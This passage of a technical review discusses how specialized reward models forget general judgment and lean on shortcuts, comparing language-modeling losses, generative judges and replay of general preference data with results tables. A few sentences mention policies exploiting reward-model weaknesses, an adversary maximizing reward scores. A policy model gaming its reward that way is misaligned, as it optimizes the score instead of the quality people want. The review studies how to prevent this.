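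Theory suggests that such shortcuts are hard to avoid. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyzes policies that weigh a fixed set of features, some relevant to quality and some spurious. A spurious feature can gain weight because preferred responses have more of it on average, as with the firm's letters, or because it tends to accompany a relevant feature and gets part of the credit. Both depend on how the data is distributed, so adding more pairs from the same source doesn't help (*Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia et al., 2026).

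The useful cues also differ between domains. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that separate preferred from rejected responses in RewardBench 2. In the Safety domain, apologetic refusals were a perfect predictor wherever they appeared, while nine of the ten best predictors in the Focus domain involved features like length and formatting. A model that learned either set of cues would gain little from it in the other domain.

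Reliance on shortcuts is well documented in reward models. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations that targeted such shortcuts. Further training on pairs built to counter the shortcuts lowered the figure by 6.9 points, which is evidence that the training data helps cause them. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model correctly preferred August 2, 1776 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, but switched to July 4 after the researchers added a warning to the right answer and a sentence calling the wrong one helpful and safe. Neither experiment followed a general reward model through specialization, so the role of shortcuts in forgetting is still an inference.

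### Abilities that no longer reach the score

A model can lose accuracy on a task without losing the underlying ability. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

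To find out whether the old facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this early in the new training, and to 96% at the end. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so the model must still have stored them. The researchers call this spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the task.

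Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced one way this can happen in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. Training on new facts moved the hidden states of all the old facts in a common direction. This kept the model from producing the old answers, though the differences between the states stayed mostly intact. Subtracting the common shift eliminated this collapse in a small transformer. Training also eroded individual facts more slowly, and that damage was lasting.

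That mechanism would work differently in a scalar reward model. If training adds the same vector s to the final hidden states of both responses, both scores change by u · s and their difference stays the same. Hidden abilities would have to come from something else, such as a reward head that has rotated away from the directions that matter for general judgment, or hidden states that have rotated relative to the head.

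One can test whether specialization removed general information from the network's hidden states by freezing the specialized network, refitting only the reward head on a small set of general pairs, and measuring accuracy on other general pairs. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) uses the same approach for classifiers, comparing the accuracy of the best linear head before and after new training. Suppose specialization lowers a reward model's general accuracy from 80% to 72%. If a refitted head scores 79% on the old network and 78% on the new one, the hidden states still contain nearly all the information. If it scores only 72% on the new one, they have lost information that a linear head could use before.

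The result needs a baseline, because a refitted head can learn to judge from the refitting pairs themselves. Pairs about one proof can teach a reward model something about judging another, whereas in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, questions about one person could not teach the model another person's birthday. The baseline is the same refit on the base model, before any reward model training. If that also scores 78%, the recovery is not evidence that general judgment survived. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) illustrates the problem with an image classifier. After training moved on to new tasks, refitted accuracy on an old task quickly fell to its level before the network had trained on that task. A head with 4,096 weights can also usually fit 500 pairs perfectly without learning anything general, so it needs a penalty that keeps its weights small or close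 to the old head's.

If refitting the head fails to restore an ability, that doesn't prove the ability is gone. Zheng and colleagues traced much of the disruption to the bottom layers of their model and retrained the whole network to reverse it. Changing the head alone might not have been enough.

A successful refit shows where the damage is but not what caused it. The law firm's reward model would pass the test easily, because its hidden states still encode correctness and a new head could set w back to 0. Retraining the last layer on a small balanced dataset is an established way to reduce image classifiers' reliance on shortcuts, although Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that the retrained classifiers were still susceptible to them. The evidence for spurious forgetting comes from language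 models that recall facts or refuse harmful requests, so we don't yet know whether it accounts for much of the loss in specialized reward models. The refit test could help answer that question.

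## Adding a language modeling loss

Instead of replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a reward head, developers can keep both. The two heads then read the same hidden states, and training combines two losses:

total loss = ranking loss + μ × next-token loss on the preferred responses

The ranking loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on the two scores. The next-token loss, weighted by the constant μ, is low when the model can predict each token of the preferred response from the tokens before it. Researchers also call it an imitation loss because it trains the model to write like the preferred responses. Developers can remove the language head after training, so the added loss doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished reward model.

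The ranking loss gives one comparison per pair, and its gradient enters the network only through the hidden state at the last token. The next-token loss gives a target at every position. Predicting the next line of a proof requires hidden states that encode the proof so far, so this loss should penalize changes that destroy that information. It is therefore a plausible remedy for distorted features.

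A language modeling loss is a weaker remedy for shortcuts. The law firm's reward model scored letters by correctness plus w times formality. Hidden states that are good for predicting text would encode both qualities, but the next-token loss doesn't train the reward head, which contains w. Reward training could therefore still raise w until formality outweighs correctness. The loss also doesn't keep the model close to where it started. If all the text is legal writing, the network may get better at predicting legal letters and worse at representing poems.

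A value of μ also means little unless the reader knows whether the developer averages the next-token loss over tokens or sums it. Suppose a preferred response has 200 tokens and the model's loss is 1.5 per token. The next-token loss is 1.5 if averaged and 300 if summed. With μ = 0.1, it contributes 0.15 or 30 to the total loss, compared with a ranking loss of 0.69 for a model that guesses.

### Preference model pretraining

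The combined loss goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021). Human judgments are expensive, so to learn more from a few thousand of them, Askell, Bai and colleagues added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary language model pretraining and training on the small preference dataset. This stage uses millions of pairs of texts that website users had already labeled through their votes and edits. On Stack Exchange and Reddit, the better text was the one with more upvotes. On Wikipedia, it was the version of a page that an editor restored after suspected vandalism.

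They compared four setups: no extra stage, ranking loss only, next-token loss only, and both losses with equal weight. They then trained each model on the target task in the same way. The next-token loss alone made little difference, which is unsurprising because it only continued the model's pretraining. The ranking loss alone helped when the target task had few examples, but with more examples it left the model worse than skipping the stage. Using both losses together helped consistently.

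Askell and colleagues suspect that the ranking loss alone teaches the model trivial features, such as the length of a text or how often certain tokens occur, and that predicting text forces it to use more substantial ones. The four-way comparison doesn't test this hypothesis directly.

Another of their experiments shows a problem that the next-token loss can't solve. They invented an arbitrary ranking of 676 two-letter symbols and pretrained models on scrambled versions of it. The more scrambled the pretraining ranking was, the more examples a model needed to learn the correct one, and beyond some point pretraining was worse than no pretraining. The difficulty was the conflict between the two rankings, and learning to predict the symbols would not teach a model which ones should rank higher.

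All of this concerns how well a model learns its next task, which is a separate question from whether the same loss helps it remember the previous one.

### A direct test with four writing styles

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 91,000 general pairs labeled for helpfulness or harmlessness. They then specialized a copy of it for each of four domains, using preferences simulated by ChatGPT, which answered questions in each domain's style. The rejected answers were the original answers from the Alpaca dataset and the answers in the other three styles. This gave four pairs per question and a set of about 52,000 pairs, of which they held out 5% for testing.

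They measured general accuracy on the helpful and harmless test pairs, WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM. WebGPT has human ratings of answers to questions. GPT-4-LLM has answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older model called OPT-IML, graded by GPT-4. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the four styles. For the helpful and harmless pairs, it uses the geometric mean of the two accuracies, as they do.

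| Model | Narrow | Helpful and harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, before specialization | not given | 72.76 | 64.02 | 90.81 |
| Specialized, ranking loss only | 83.07 | 71.98 | 60.67 | 85.37 |
| Specialized, μ = 0.1 | 82.90 | 72.06 | 60.75 | 84.60 |
| Specialized, μ = 1 | 78.94 | 72.37 | 61.59 | 84.78 |
| General model with more data, before specialization | not given | 72.85 | 71.34 | 96.84 |
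| The same, specialized with ranking loss only | 82.16 | 72.38 | 67.99 | 96.54 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude from their training curves that μ = 0.1 preserves general judgment significantly better while barely lowering narrow accuracy. The accuracies in their appendix support only the claim about narrow accuracy. Accuracy on helpful and harmless pairs fell by 0.78 points without the extra loss and by 0.70 with it, a difference of less than one pair in a thousand. On GPT-4-LLM, adding the loss increased the drop from 5.4 to 6.2 points.

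With μ = 1, forgetting on helpful and harmless pairs fell by half, to 0.39 points, but narrow accuracy fell by more than four points. A model that learns less from the narrow data will usually forget less too, so adding the language modeling loss may be no better than stopping training early.

The experiment gave the language modeling loss little damage to prevent. Training was gentle, with one pass over the data and a learning rate of one millionth, and the general model's score fell by less than a point on the kind of pairs it had been trained to judge. The added loss might look more useful where the damage is greater, but it didn't help in the one such case in the study.

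It comes from a fifth style, called "normal", for which the original Alpaca answers, written by an older OpenAI model, counted as better than ChatGPT's. After this training, accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell from 90.8% to 33.1%, so the reward model ranked most pairs incorrectly. Adding the next-token loss lowered accuracy further, to 30.1% with μ = 0.1 and 23.7% with μ = 1.

Some of this fall may be intended, since the new data taught the model to prefer an older system's answers and both datasets draw their questions from Alpaca. But the new preference doesn't require ranking OPT-IML above GPT-4. A likely explanation is that the model learned to favor short, plain answers as a shortcut, which would often lead it to reject GPT-4's fuller ones. In the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, the original answers to questions that need an explanation are shorter than ChatGPT's. Adding a language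 modeling loss wouldn't correct this, because it trains the model to imitate the same short, plain answers.

A wider range of general data helped much more. For the last two rows of the table, the researchers added WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM pairs to the general stage and then specialized the model as before. Forgetting fell from 5.4 points to 0.3 on GPT-4-LLM and from 0.78 to 0.47 on helpful and harmless pairs, while narrow accuracy dropped by 0.9 points. In the "normal" style, accuracy on GPT-4-LLM ended at 78.5% instead of 33.1%. The extra data didn't reduce forgetting on WebGPT, where accuracy fell by 3.35 points with or without it. Adding the next-token loss with μ = 0.1 to the model trained on the extra data changed the averages by no more than about 0.3 points.

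Training on text at an earlier stage didn't help either:

- When the researchers used the next-token loss in the general stage, with μ = 0.1, the model lost fewer points on helpful and harmless pairs during specialization. But it started lower and ended at 71.76%, below the 71.98% of the model trained without it. On GPT-4-LLM it ended almost eight points lower. Cheng and colleagues suggest that imitating the helpful and harmless dialogues pulled the model away from text like GPT-4-LLM's.
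- They also replaced LLaMA with Alpaca, which is LLaMA after further training to imitate 52,000 model-written answers. The Alpaca-based reward model reached only 80.35% narrow accuracy and forgot 1.4 points on helpful and harmless pairs, nearly twice as much as the one built on LLaMA. The researchers think Alpaca had overfitted to its training answers.

Simulated styles are also a poor substitute for expert judgment. ChatGPT played "a humorous and witty talk show host" for entertainment and a poet for literature, so a reward model can often find the preferred answer by its tone. In other pairs, nothing distinguishes the preferred answer. For example, when asked for a ten-word sentence beginning "I love", the academic persona wrote about exploring new places with friends, and the business persona wrote about spending time with family and friends. A doctor's preference between two treatment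 plans depends on their content. Learning that kind of preference might change the network differently, so we can't tell from this experiment how well the next-token loss would work in that case.

### Regularizing the hidden states

The strongest results for the two-headed design come from the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) of Yang and colleagues. They kept the language head in training to limit the distortion that a new reward head can cause. Their loss is

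(1 − α) × ranking loss + α × text loss, with α = 0.01 by default

They tried three text losses. The first is the DPO loss, applied to the language head with a frozen copy of the base model as the reference. The second is the same loss without the frozen copy, which saves memory. The third is a form of imitation loss that uses only the preferred response:

text loss = −log σ(β log π(y|x)), with β = 0.1

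Here π(y|x) is the probability the language head gives the preferred response y. If its logarithm is −200, multiplying by β gives −20, and the text loss is almost exactly 20. Multiplied by α, this adds 0.2 to the total loss. For responses of this length, the sigmoid has almost no effect, so the formula is close to an ordinary next-token loss with a small weight. Yang and colleagues also tried the ordinary form, which worked about as well on outside tests once they had adjusted α.

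They motivate these losses with an imagined adversary. Suppose a policy tries to get the highest possible scores from the reward model r while staying close to a reference policy. A robust reward model should fit the preference data and also leave such a policy little to gain:

minimize over r: ranking loss + γ × max over π of [average r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

The constant γ weights the adversary, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The derivation has four steps.

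1. The adversary's best policy has a known form: π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Its gain, the maximum in the formula above, is the average of β log Z(x).
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
3. Scores have no natural zero, so set the average score of the preferred responses to 0. Averaging the second step over those responses shows that the adversary's gain equals the average of −β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).
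4. The reference policy is fixed, so the only part that training can change is −β log π\*(y|x) on preferred responses. This is an imitation loss.

Substituting the expression from step 2 into part of the ranking loss gives the DPO loss, because Z(x) cancels between two responses to the same prompt.

The derivation doesn't exactly match the model that the researchers built. In the derivation, the reward function completely determines π\*, but GRM's policy is a separate language head that only shares hidden states with the reward head. It can therefore assign high probability to good responses while the reward head still has weaknesses an adversary can exploit. Yang and colleagues describe the step from the derivation to GRM as a relaxation, so the case for GRM depends on its results.

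They trained Gemma 2B on 40,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. The first column below is accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection, and the other two are outside tests. All figures are percentages.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss only | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Average of three such models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
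| GRM, DPO loss | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| GRM, DPO loss without reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 |
| GRM, imitation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The imitation loss took the least compute of the three and gave the best accuracy. The 8.4-point gain on HHH-Alignment is only about two standard errors on a test of 221 pairs, but gains of similar size also appeared with 8,000 and 400,000 training pairs. With 400,000, the three versions of GRM scored between 79.2% and 79.8%, compared with 73.4% for the ranking loss alone. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text loss, because the plain model has a linear reward head, while GRM's default head has an extra layer of 1,024 units.

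Yang and colleagues also tested GRM with a linear head, which makes for a cleaner comparison. With Mistral 7B and 400,000 pairs, the average on RewardBench rose from 76.3% to 79.5%. With 40,000 pairs it rose by about ten points:

| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking loss only | 68.2 | 89.7 | 50.7 | 74.7 | 57.9 |
| Ranking loss, smoothed labels | 72.1 | 94.1 | 47.1 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
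| GRM, linear head, imitation loss | 78.3 | 96.7 | 52.4 | 81.5 | 82.5 |

More than half of the rise in the average comes from Reasoning, where accuracy was unusually sensitive to the training recipe. Label smoothing, which trains the model toward less than full confidence, raised Reasoning accuracy by 22 points without any text loss, and another variation lowered it to 43.6%. The improvement in Safety is harder to dismiss, since label smoothing reduced accuracy there.

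GRM also made policies trained or selected with its scores less prone to exploit the reward model. But all of these experiments use a single stage of preference training that starts with a new reward head, so they measure transfer rather than forgetting. The loss did much more for GRM than for Cheng and colleagues' specialized models, perhaps because those models began specialization with a trained head and a low learning rate, which left less distortion to prevent.

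Later results for GRM's loss are mixed. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained scalar reward models on 400,000 pairs from the same collection, with and without an imitation loss:

| Base model | Test | Ranking loss only (%) | With imitation loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unified-Feedback | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 79.7 |
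| Llama 3.2 3B | Unified-Feedback | 68.3 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RewardBench | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HHH-Alignment | 76.1 | 72.4 |

On every test, the loss improved the larger model and harmed the smaller one. A poorly chosen weight on the loss is one possible reason. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that ranking responses and generating text are conflicting objectives, which makes training unstable and sensitive to the balance between them. They keep a second head but train it to predict ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. This task is closer to judging, but the ratings are more expensive to collect than preferences.

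### Models that keep their language head

Generative reward models keep the language head, so an extra loss might seem unnecessary. Wang and colleagues built one, also called GRAM, that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the token "A" or "B". On RewardBench, an ordinary generative model of this kind scored 80.0% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, while the scalar model trained on the same pairs scored 74.1%. With the smaller Llama, the scores were 78.8% and 72.8%. Both generative models also beat the scalar models that had the imitation loss.

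Keeping the head isn't the same as training it to predict text, however. The loss on a verdict covers a single token. If the final layer gives the tokens "A" and "B" the raw scores z_A and z_B, and the model chooses between only these two, the loss when A is better is

−log σ(z_A − z_B)

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again. The main differences from a scalar model are that the network reads both responses together and that the output layer starts from trained weights instead of random ones, which should reduce the distortion that a random head causes. But once training starts, a loss on "A" or "B" does nothing to preserve the ability to predict any other word.

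GRAM therefore adds text prediction as a separate first stage. The model learns to write both responses to a prompt, with no label to show which is better, and then learns to choose between them. In the second stage the target is 90% confidence in the right answer instead of 100%, so the loss is lowest when the two raw scores differ by 2.2 and rises if the gap widens. The full method raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1%. Leaving out the first stage lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, so text prediction helped even though the model already had its language head.

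Wang and colleagues then specialized GRAM on summaries. With 3,000 labeled pairs it reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on all 92,000. The topic of the unlabeled text in the first stage also mattered. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 labeled pairs, accuracy was 74.7% when that text consisted of summaries, 71.6% when it was a general mixture, and 67.4% when it was the mixture without summaries. These results measure specialization gain, so they show that text prediction makes a new field easier to learn, but not how well the model still judges the old ones.

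The drop in safety accuracy in *VERA* shows that keeping a language head does not prevent forgetting either. Generative models are also slower to use. To score one response, GRAM needs a second response for comparison and reads the pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first position. Judges that write out their reasons take longer still. A scalar model with a temporary language head avoids these steps, so the extra loss is still worth considering.

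### What the model learns to write

Few researchers have tried the loss on specialized reward models since 2023. The closest recent test comes from a separate team. *Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to judge how well an edited picture follows an instruction. The language head can't imitate the preferred response, which is an image, so the team had GPT-5 write critiques of 200,000 examples and trained the language head to reproduce them. They gave the text loss a weight of 0.7 and the ranking loss 0.3. The reward model writes nothing when it scores a picture.

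Only the text changed in the experiment, while the images and preference labels stayed the same, so the results show how much the choice of text matters. Both benchmarks test judgments of images.

| Text for the language head | EditReward-Bench (%) | MMRB2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Short descriptions of the images | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques written without seeing the original score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
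| Critiques written to fit the original score | 85.1 | 69.3 |
| Critiques shuffled among the examples | 68.3 | 59.2 |

The shuffled critiques lowered accuracy by 11 points on the first benchmark, which suggests that fluent text alone isn't enough to protect the network's features. Descriptions of the right images helped a little, and reasons for the judgment helped most. The effective rank of the hidden states, a measure of how many independent directions they use, was 92 with critiques and 47 without. That fits the idea that a model trained with the ranking loss alone relies on a few simple cues, though a higher rank doesn't show that the additional directions are useful for judging.

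*Joint Reward Modeling* measures accuracy only in the field that the model was trained for, not whether the model keeps its general judgment, but it suggests an experiment for text reward models. Cheng and colleagues trained the language head on the preferred answers, which show how a good business answer sounds but not why a manager would choose it. A critique could give the reason and its limits, for example that the answer is better because a manager needs the cost first. This might keep a specialized reward model from applying the same preference to bedtime stories. Testing this would require specializing the general model once with critiques and once without, and scoring it on the same general pairs before and after each time.

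## Replaying general preference data

Replay means mixing data from earlier training into later training. A developer specializing a general reward model can keep some of the labeled general preference pairs and train on them alongside the narrow ones. If the model starts to misjudge the general pairs, their loss rises and training pushes the rankings back toward the labels. Unlike a language modeling loss, the loss on these pairs trains the reward head as well as the network underneath.

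Joint training also uses general data, but it starts again from the base language model and fits general and narrow pairs together. The model has no earlier judgment to forget, but every new domain requires a full training run. Joint training is also a useful baseline for replay. If a jointly trained model judges general pairs worse than a model trained on general pairs alone, the two kinds of preference interfere with each other, and replay is unlikely to do much better.

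Cheng and colleagues reduced forgetting in their four-style experiment by broadening the general training stage, which adds variety only before specialization. Another method replays pretraining text during specialization with a next-token loss. This doesn't train the reward head, but it can help the model learn the new task. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites a result by Kotha and Liang that replaying generic text made language models up to 2.06 times as efficient at learning from their target data.

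### What a small share of general data can do

If a share ρ of the training pairs is to be general, N narrow pairs require

G = N × ρ / (1 − ρ)

general pairs. A 90/10 mix with 50,000 narrow pairs therefore needs 50,000 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 5,556 general ones. An even mix needs 50,000. "Ten percent replay" can also mean 10% of the old dataset, which is a different amount. If the general stage used 200,000 pairs, a tenth of them is 20,000, or 29% of the new mix. And if the developer kept only 1,000 general pairs, a 10% mix repeats each of them five or six times for every pass over the narrow data, so the model may memorize them.

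With g_G and g_N again as the gradients of the general and narrow losses, one step on the mix changes the general loss by roughly

−η [(1 − ρ)(g_G · g_N) + ρ‖g_G‖²]

The last term always lowers the general loss. But g_G is close to zero when specialization starts, so replay can't prevent the initial damage. Replay starts to counteract the damage once the damage has made g_G larger.

The law firm's reward model fell to 50% general accuracy once w, its weight on formality, passed 0.5. Replay would add general pairs to its training data, with the correct answer being the more formal one in half of them and the less formal one in the other half. If general pairs make up 10% of the mix, the loss is lowest at w = 2.1, so general accuracy still ends at 50%. Keeping w below 0.5 requires a mix that is about half general pairs.

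The result changes if the model has another weight, v, that counts formality only in legal letters. The score of a letter then depends on w + v, and the score of anything else depends on w alone. Narrow training raises both weights equally because they affect a letter's score in the same way. General pairs depend only on w, so when they are added, the model can fit both kinds of data by raising v and returning w to 0. Even a small share of general pairs favors this solution, though training may take longer with a smaller share. A large network can usually tell a legal letter from a bedtime story, so 10% could be enough in practice. But the general pairs have to include cases where the less formal answer is better.

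### Mixed data in reward models

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) is a precedent for the 90/10 mix. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and gave the safety model about 10% helpfulness data. Meta found that this especially helped accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe, which makes sense because safety gives no basis for choosing between them. However, the safety model started from a chat model, not a general reward model, so the result supports joint training on varied data but doesn't show that the mix prevents forgetting.

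Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what to do with old preferences when new ones arrive in rounds. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human labelers and picked the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on one of three datasets: the latest pairs, a sample of the same size from all rounds so far, or all the pairs collected. They trained a policy on the new model's scores and used the large model to grade it.

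Training on all the pairs collected so far produced the best policies from the second round on. The mixed sample did only slightly better than the latest pairs alone. By the fourth round the full collection was four times as large as each of the other two datasets, so most of its advantage probably came from having more data, not older data. Training on the full collection also takes more compute, since one pass per round over four rounds covers 10,000 pairs instead of 4,000.

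Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old reward models instead of the old data. Averaging the scores or the weights of all the models so far gave no significant gain over using the newest model. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked nearly as well as keeping all the data by the fourth round. But they trained every reward model afresh from the same base model, so there was no earlier preference training whose effects could be lost. The study tests whether old pairs still add useful coverage, and measures this by the quality of the policy rather than by accuracy on old pairs.

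A scalar reward model for images comes closer to a test of retention. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes an update of HPSv3, which scores pictures made from text prompts, using about 203,000 new preference pairs from a more capable image generator. Each training step computes one gradient on new pairs, g_new, and another on old pairs, g_ref. If their inner product is positive, the step uses g_new as it is. Otherwise it removes the part that opposes g_ref:

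g_proj = g_new − (g_new · g_ref / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

The step then leaves the loss on the old batch unchanged to first order. The old pairs only restrict the direction of the step, whereas ordinary replay also trains the model to rank them.

After this stage, accuracy on the old model's test set was a little over 77%, compared with 76.9% for the original HPSv3. That is encouraging, but the developers had also switched to a newer underlying network, and a better network could hide some forgetting. The projection also may not help everywhere, since accuracy fell in Bhandari and colleagues' DPO policies even though there was little opposing gradient to remove.

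### A general stage without replay

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained scalar reward models for code, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, in two stages. The first stage used more than 110,000 general preference pairs, although about 42,000 of them came from a code retrieval dataset. The rest covered helpfulness, harmlessness, instruction following and similar criteria. The second stage used more than 350,000 pairs, all about code, with labels for correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Some of these came from the same retrieval dataset, but the second stage replayed none of the ordinary conversation from the first.

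They left out the general stage to test its contribution. Both training stages normally included a language modeling loss on the preferred response, and the second also had a small penalty on large scores. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on code, in percent.

| Training | Average | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 89.8 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
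| Without the extra losses | 87.2 | 89.4 | 82.0 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Without the extra losses or the general stage | 85.1 | 86.4 | 81.9 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 89.0 |

The general stage added about two points on average, mostly in correctness and readability. This experiment, like the others in *Themis*, measures judgments of code. It shows that training on general preferences helps a model specialize, but not how many of those preferences the model kept after training on 350,000 code pairs. Measuring that would require testing the model on general pairs after each stage.

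A model trained only on readability pairs scored 71.1% on readability, while a model trained on all five criteria scored 86.1%. The broader model also beat specialists in the other four criteria on their own criteria. It had more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, but it shows that adding other preferences doesn't necessarily reduce the gain from specialization.

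### Small buffers in preference-trained policies

Direct evidence on the size of the replay buffer comes only from work on policies. *COPR* (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama on three tasks in sequence: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarizing Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. While learning each new task, it replayed 5% of the preference data from earlier ones, or 1,760 examples from the first task and 740 from the second.

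For each old prompt, the method stores a target distribution over the available responses, based on their ranking and on the policy before it trained on that prompt's task. During a new task, it penalizes the policy for moving further from these targets than it was when the task began, and raises the weight of the penalty when the policy crosses that limit. Separate reward models and a sentiment classifier graded the results on a scale from 0 to 1, shown here multiplied by 100.

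| Old data replayed | Method | Final average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No penalty on old tasks | 70.0 | 5.4 |
| 1% | COPR | 76.4 | 4.1 |
| 2% | COPR | 77.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% | COPR | 77.4 | 2.9 |
| 10% | COPR | 78.4 | 1.9 |
| 5% | The new-task loss, applied to old data | 75.5 | 3.1 |
| 5% | DPO | 75.8 | 2.4 |

Replaying even 1% of the old data helped, and 2% gave most of the benefit. Forgetting increased between 2% and 5%, but differences of less than a point mean little here, with three random seeds per setting. The table only weakly supports the claim in *COPR* that its penalty prevents forgetting better than plain replay. Replacing the penalty with ordinary replay raised forgetting by 0.2 points, and DPO with replay forgot slightly less than COPR did. COPR's advantage is a higher final average.

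The three tasks are also easy to tell apart by their prompts, so the policy can learn a separate rule for each. A doctor's preferences and a general user's preferences can apply to the same question, and in that case a few hundred old examples might protect much less.

### When the general pairs are unavailable

A developer who downloads a reward model often can't get the data behind it. One substitute is data generated by the starting model. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested this in *InstructReplay* on language models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on new facts from recent biomedical articles or from technical documents about energy and engineering.

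After ordinary fine-tuning, SmolLM3-3B gained 21 points on the biomedical questions, but its accuracy on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 71% to 9%. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models began to answer everything briefly. Across all settings, their median response to IFEval prompts shrank from 190 words to 20.

Before fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues had each model answer 9,600 general instructions once. They drew these equally from instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. During fine-tuning, every batch contained as many of these saved answers as new facts, and the loss was

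loss on new facts + 0.25 × KL divergence from the frozen starting model on the saved answers

The KL term compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position in a saved answer. The researchers also tried applying this term to other text instead, and replacing it with an ordinary next-token loss. In the table, forgetting is the average decline across five general benchmarks, and gain is the increase in correct answers about the new facts. Both are in percentage points, averaged over three models and two domains.

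| What training replays | Forgetting | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| Starting model's predictions on the new-fact answers | 20.6 | 14.0 |
| Starting model's predictions on text it wrote without a prompt | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| A dataset's answers to the general instructions | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Starting model's own answers, next-token loss | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| Starting model's own answers, full probabilities | 2.4 | 15.5 |

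The choice of text mattered far more than the form of the loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also finds that matching full probabilities on replayed data prevents slightly more forgetting than next-token prediction, whether the data is real or written by the model. It adds that forgetting depends on model size, dataset size and learning rates, so the same amount of replay won't protect every model equally.

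The dataset's answers caused more than twice as much forgetting as the model's own answers with the same loss. On SmolLM3, they lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 18.2 points in one domain and 12.3 in the other. Good answers from another source can pull a model away from its starting point. Replaying a public preference dataset instead of the original carries a similar risk, since the public dataset's labelers may have had different standards.

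A judge model can use this method almost unchanged. Before specialization, it writes verdicts on a varied set of general pairs, and the developer replays those verdicts. A scalar reward model outputs only a score, so the developer collects general prompts, has a language model write two responses to each, and records which one the unspecialized reward model scores higher. Some of these labels will be wrong, which is acceptable if the aim is to keep the model's judgment as it was, but replaying them can't correct its old mistakes.

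Training on hard labels widens the gap between two responses' scores even when the model has forgotten nothing. For example, if the frozen original model scores one response 0.8 above the other, which corresponds to a 69% preference, a hard label treats that preference as certain. Training the new model to match the original's scores instead of its verdicts avoids this.

Shi and colleagues did not test reward models, and their 28-point loss is a poor guide to how much a reward model would lose. Much of the loss came from answers that were too short or in the wrong format. A scalar reward model can't fail in that way, but a judge that has to reason in writing before its verdict is more exposed to such failures. On MMLU, which they scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by only 0.4 points on average. The experiments also ran for only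 300 training steps, and the benchmarks covered much the same kinds of task as the replayed instructions.

Developers who have some of the original data can combine it with generated examples. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model on a mix of new material, part of its original post-training data, and examples written by the unmodified model. Generating examples also lets developers target abilities they particularly want to keep.

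### How much to replay

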